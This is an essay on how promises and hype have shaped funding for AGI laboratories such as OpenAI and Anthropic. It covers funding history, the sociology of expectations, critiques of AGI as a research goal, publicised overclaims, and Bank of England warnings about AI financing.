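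OpenAI announced at its founding that donors had committed $1 billion. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, until Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" (Fortune, 2024). Musk offered to cover whatever others did not. According to OpenAI (2024), he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, so the non-profit received about 14% of the announced sum. OpenAI published these figures while Musk was suing it and had a strong motive to make him look ungenerous, but the figures also reflect badly on its own announcement.

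In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders began calculating how much compute an AGI might need, and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed about the scale, and after leaving OpenAI he wrote to them in December 2018: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." To pay for hardware, OpenAI set up a company in 2019 that could take investors' money.

| Date | Money | What the company had shown by then |
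|---|---|---|
| 2010 | £2 million for DeepMind | No results |
| January 2014 | $600 million from Google to buy DeepMind | A program that learned Atari games |
| December 2015 | $1 billion promised to OpenAI, about $135 million received | No results of its own |
| July 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft for OpenAI | GPT-2 |
| January 2023 | A reported $10 billion from Microsoft for OpenAI | ChatGPT |
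| March 2026 | $122 billion for OpenAI | Products with hundreds of millions of users |
| May 2026 | $65 billion for Anthropic | Rapidly growing sales |
| November 2026 | $117.6 billion for Anthropic | Quarterly revenue 12 times that of a year earlier |

Believers and promises were enough to start both laboratories. Far larger sums came only after the laboratories, or others in the field, had produced something outsiders could see working. Reasoned doubt explains this timing at least as well as stigma does, since sceptical investors would also have waited for evidence. Stigma could still explain why so few people offered the first few million.

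The sums raised in 2026 are hard to compare with anything earlier. Anthropic (2026) received about $91.6 billion from its public share offering and another $26 billion from seven companies that sell chips, memory or computing. The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026) gives a lower figure because the banks had not yet used their option to buy extra shares. The offering price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). OpenAI's latest fundraising has gone less smoothly. In September investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion of a planned $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*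 (2026) reported on 2 December that the company had extended the unfinished round.

### Was there an AGI Sputnik?

In 2012 Ben Goertzel conjectured that an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to set off a race for funding, would end the shortage of money. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of the original Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States had created NASA and ARPA.

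In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Hodson writes that 280 million people watched and that the win came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. In July 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". But AlphaGo could only play Go, and no comparable American programme followed.

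Hassabis told Fortune that AlphaGo was the starting gun for the modern AI era, "including things like OpenAI", and that OpenAI's founders had watched the match. They may well have, but they had announced OpenAI three months before the match.

ChatGPT fits the conjecture better. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and anyone could use the same program to write essays, explain jokes and correct code. Google, Meta and many new companies hurried to compete. The underlying model was only a modest advance on models that had been available to programmers for months. The main change was that the public could now see what language models did. Sputnik had a similar effect on the public, since American officials already knew that the Soviet Union was building rockets.

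Some of the money was already coming before ChatGPT was released. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, and newspapers reported in October 2022 that it was discussing a further investment. Goertzel was right that a striking demonstration could start a race, but it took several over ten years, not the one he had expected. Private investors also supplied most of the money, whereas governments had paid for the space race.

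### How a promise can speed a field up

Sociologists of technology have a theory of why promises and funding are so closely connected, much of which Harro van Lente set out in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*. Someone promises that a technology will be able to do something. If funders and other researchers take the promise seriously, they put it on their agenda and set aside money and people for it. Competitors join in because they fear being left behind. The promise then becomes a requirement, since people who accepted money have to deliver and even those who stayed out have to explain why.

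Moore's law, a well-known example, began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation and forecast about chips. Chipmakers came to plan around it because each expected its rivals to keep up, and their effort helped make the forecast come true.

Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed this research in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They described expectations as performative, meaning that a statement about the future can help bring that future about by attracting interest, justifying investment and guiding what people work on. They also found that hype followed by disappointment is common, and that the people closest to the research are often less certain than its funders.

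OpenAI's $1 billion announcement fits this account well. Most of the money was only pledged, but the figure helped a new laboratory look like a credible rival to Google when it was trying to hire people whom Google could pay more. Those people then built the models that actually brought in billions of dollars. Nobody can say whether a pledge of $100 million would have been enough to recruit them.

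Overclaiming need not slow a field down overall. Suppose honest forecasts would bring in 10 units of money a year, while an overclaim brings in 20 a year for five years, after which disappointed funders give only 5 a year for the next ten. Over the 15 years the field receives 5 × 20 + 10 × 5 = 150 units, the same as with honest forecasts, and two-thirds of it comes in the first five years. If the lean period lasts longer, the field receives less than honest forecasts would have brought. Early money also buys less hardware. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, it buys nearly 14 times as much after ten years.

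The calculation leaves out skilled people who leave during the lean years and don't return. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, worries about this kind of sudden decline and thinks realistic expectations would harm researchers much less. He advises researchers who speak to journalists to mention older successes, such as spam filters, to show how long useful products take to mature. But he admits that one careful researcher is unlikely to change what the public thinks of the field. Researchers therefore have an incentive to exaggerate, because a person who does so keeps most of the benefit while everyone shares the damage.

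### The case against AGI as the goal

Earlier critics had mostly objected that AGI was impossible or disreputable, but by 2025 critics were objecting to its dominance as a research goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. They presented the paper at the ICML conference, and some of them work for AI companies, including Google.

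One trap is to assume that people who use the term AGI share a goal. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but a reported agreement with Microsoft defined it as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Another trap is bad science, because if nobody has defined the goal, almost any result can count as progress towards it and none can count against it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that researchers present AGI as a purely technical aim, even though choosing which abilities count as intelligence involves social and ethical judgements.

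They call a fourth trap the goal lottery, after Sara Hooker's hardware lottery. A goal can win because it attracts money or suits the times, even if nobody has shown that it is worth pursuing. A fifth trap, "generality debt", is putting off decisions about what a tool is for by calling it general, which makes it hard to test. The last trap is that pursuing AGI through ever larger models excludes people who cannot afford the compute, including most university researchers. It also excludes experts in other subjects and the people who will have to live with the results.

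Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue a variety of goals and approaches, and let a wider group of people choose them. They consider the reply that AGI would be a good goal if it were better defined. In 2023, for example, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to define it by proposing levels of AGI similar to those used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such efforts might avoid some of the traps, but they still reject the goal. They think "intelligence" and "generality" carry so much cultural weight that even careful researchers will feed the hype, and that people will use the hype to ask for more power and resources.

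That last point is close to van Lente's theory, and OpenAI's early history supports it. The claim about bad science has less support, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples of poor work without comparing AGI research with other AI research. They reasonably cite the long neglect of deep learning as a reason to support many approaches. But laboratories that wanted AGI helped develop deep learning into general language models, so a field with many goals would have had good reason to make AGI one of them. That doesn't justify giving those laboratories most of the world's computing power, which is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to.

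### What an overclaim costs now

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that Weil's claim was a serious misrepresentation. Marking a problem "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, which was useful but very different from solving the problems. Weil deleted the post.

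The mistake embarrassed OpenAI but had no visible effect on its funding. The company raised $122 billion five months later. The mistake did make people more careful. When AI systems solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that, as far as he and others knew, no earlier proof existed. He also keeps a public list of AI contributions that separates new solutions from ones later found in the literature. By the end of 2026, AI had helped to settle many far more famous problems, and Weil's claim looked premature rather than absurd.

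Mathematicians corrected Weil within about a day, whereas Herbert Simon's forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s took ten or twenty years to fail. A quick correction limits how much money anyone can commit based on a false claim. Mathematical claims are unusually easy to check, however, because people can check a proof, and computers can now check many of them.

GPT-5 disappointed many people on its release in August 2025. Altman had encouraged high expectations, the launch went badly, and some users asked for the previous model back. The critic Gary Marcus wrote in the *New York Times* that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

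GPT-5 alone could not prove that progress had stopped. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, it is 1.05 points above GPT-4, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI released it about two years and five months after GPT-4, so progress between the two models was somewhat slower than the trend, but it clearly continued. OpenAI had also released several models in between, so users were comparing GPT-5 with models much better than GPT-4.

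Investors mostly ignored the disappointment, and AI companies' valuations kept rising. The effect on policy is harder to judge. The administration had published a plan for light regulation two weeks before GPT-5 appeared. Krishnan's argument suited that plan, so officials may have used the model's reception to defend a decision they had already made. Overclaiming still does harm, because a company that implies AGI is about to arrive and then releases an ordinary improvement gives an easy argument to people who want to dismiss the whole subject.

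A failed forecast did even less harm to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September AI was writing far less than that across the industry, but Anthropic raised $13 billion that month.

Investors forgive failed predictions about intelligence, probably because they can now judge AI companies by their sales. They seem less forgiving of disappointing revenue. AI companies' shares fell in October 2026 after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, much less than people had believed, although still 77% more than a year earlier (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

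### How lost confidence could cut compute

The Bank of England warned about the risks of AI financing in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

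The Bank put these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that this figure combines existing debt with leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and is not a loss. Many of these commitments do not appear on the companies' balance sheets. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

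Anthropic's share sale is an example of this circularity. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other suppliers bought $26 billion of its shares, and Anthropic spends heavily on the kind of chips and computing they sell. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, the suppliers could lose orders and the value of their Anthropic shares at the same time, leaving them less money to invest in other AI companies.

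A year earlier, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly from lenders. If lenders lost confidence, they would charge higher interest or refuse to lend. Developers would then cancel data centres and chip orders.

If the outside half of the money disappeared for a year and the companies kept up their own spending, new purchases of computing power would be about three quarters of the previous year's, because Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more compute each year. At the recent rate of growth, they would have been 2.5 times the previous year's. Total computing power would still rise by about 45%, assuming that sales had been growing at that rate for years and nobody switched off old chips. But a laboratory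 that wanted five times as much compute for its next model would have to take it from someone else or wait.

OpenAI looks more exposed to a crash than most. Deutscher cites a report from July that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, over 13 times its annualised revenue. It can spread the payments over many years, and its revenue is growing quickly, but it depends on investors to cover the shortfall in the meantime. Alphabet and Microsoft earn large profits from other businesses and could keep building for longer. A crash might therefore slow AI research and concentrate it in fewer companies.

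The damage would come faster than in earlier AI winters. Wilson notes that James Hendler estimated the American cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have their effect, because projects that already had funding continued. Leading laboratories now rely on having much more compute each year, so they could feel the loss of new data centres within a year or two. But existing chips would keep working after a crash, and if bankrupt owners sold them cheaply, university researchers might run experiments they cannot afford today.

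According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said this could begin if markets overvalued the returns, profits arrived late, or public trust weakened. Overclaiming could contribute to any of these, but competition could also delay profits by keeping prices low, even if the technology does everything its makers promised.
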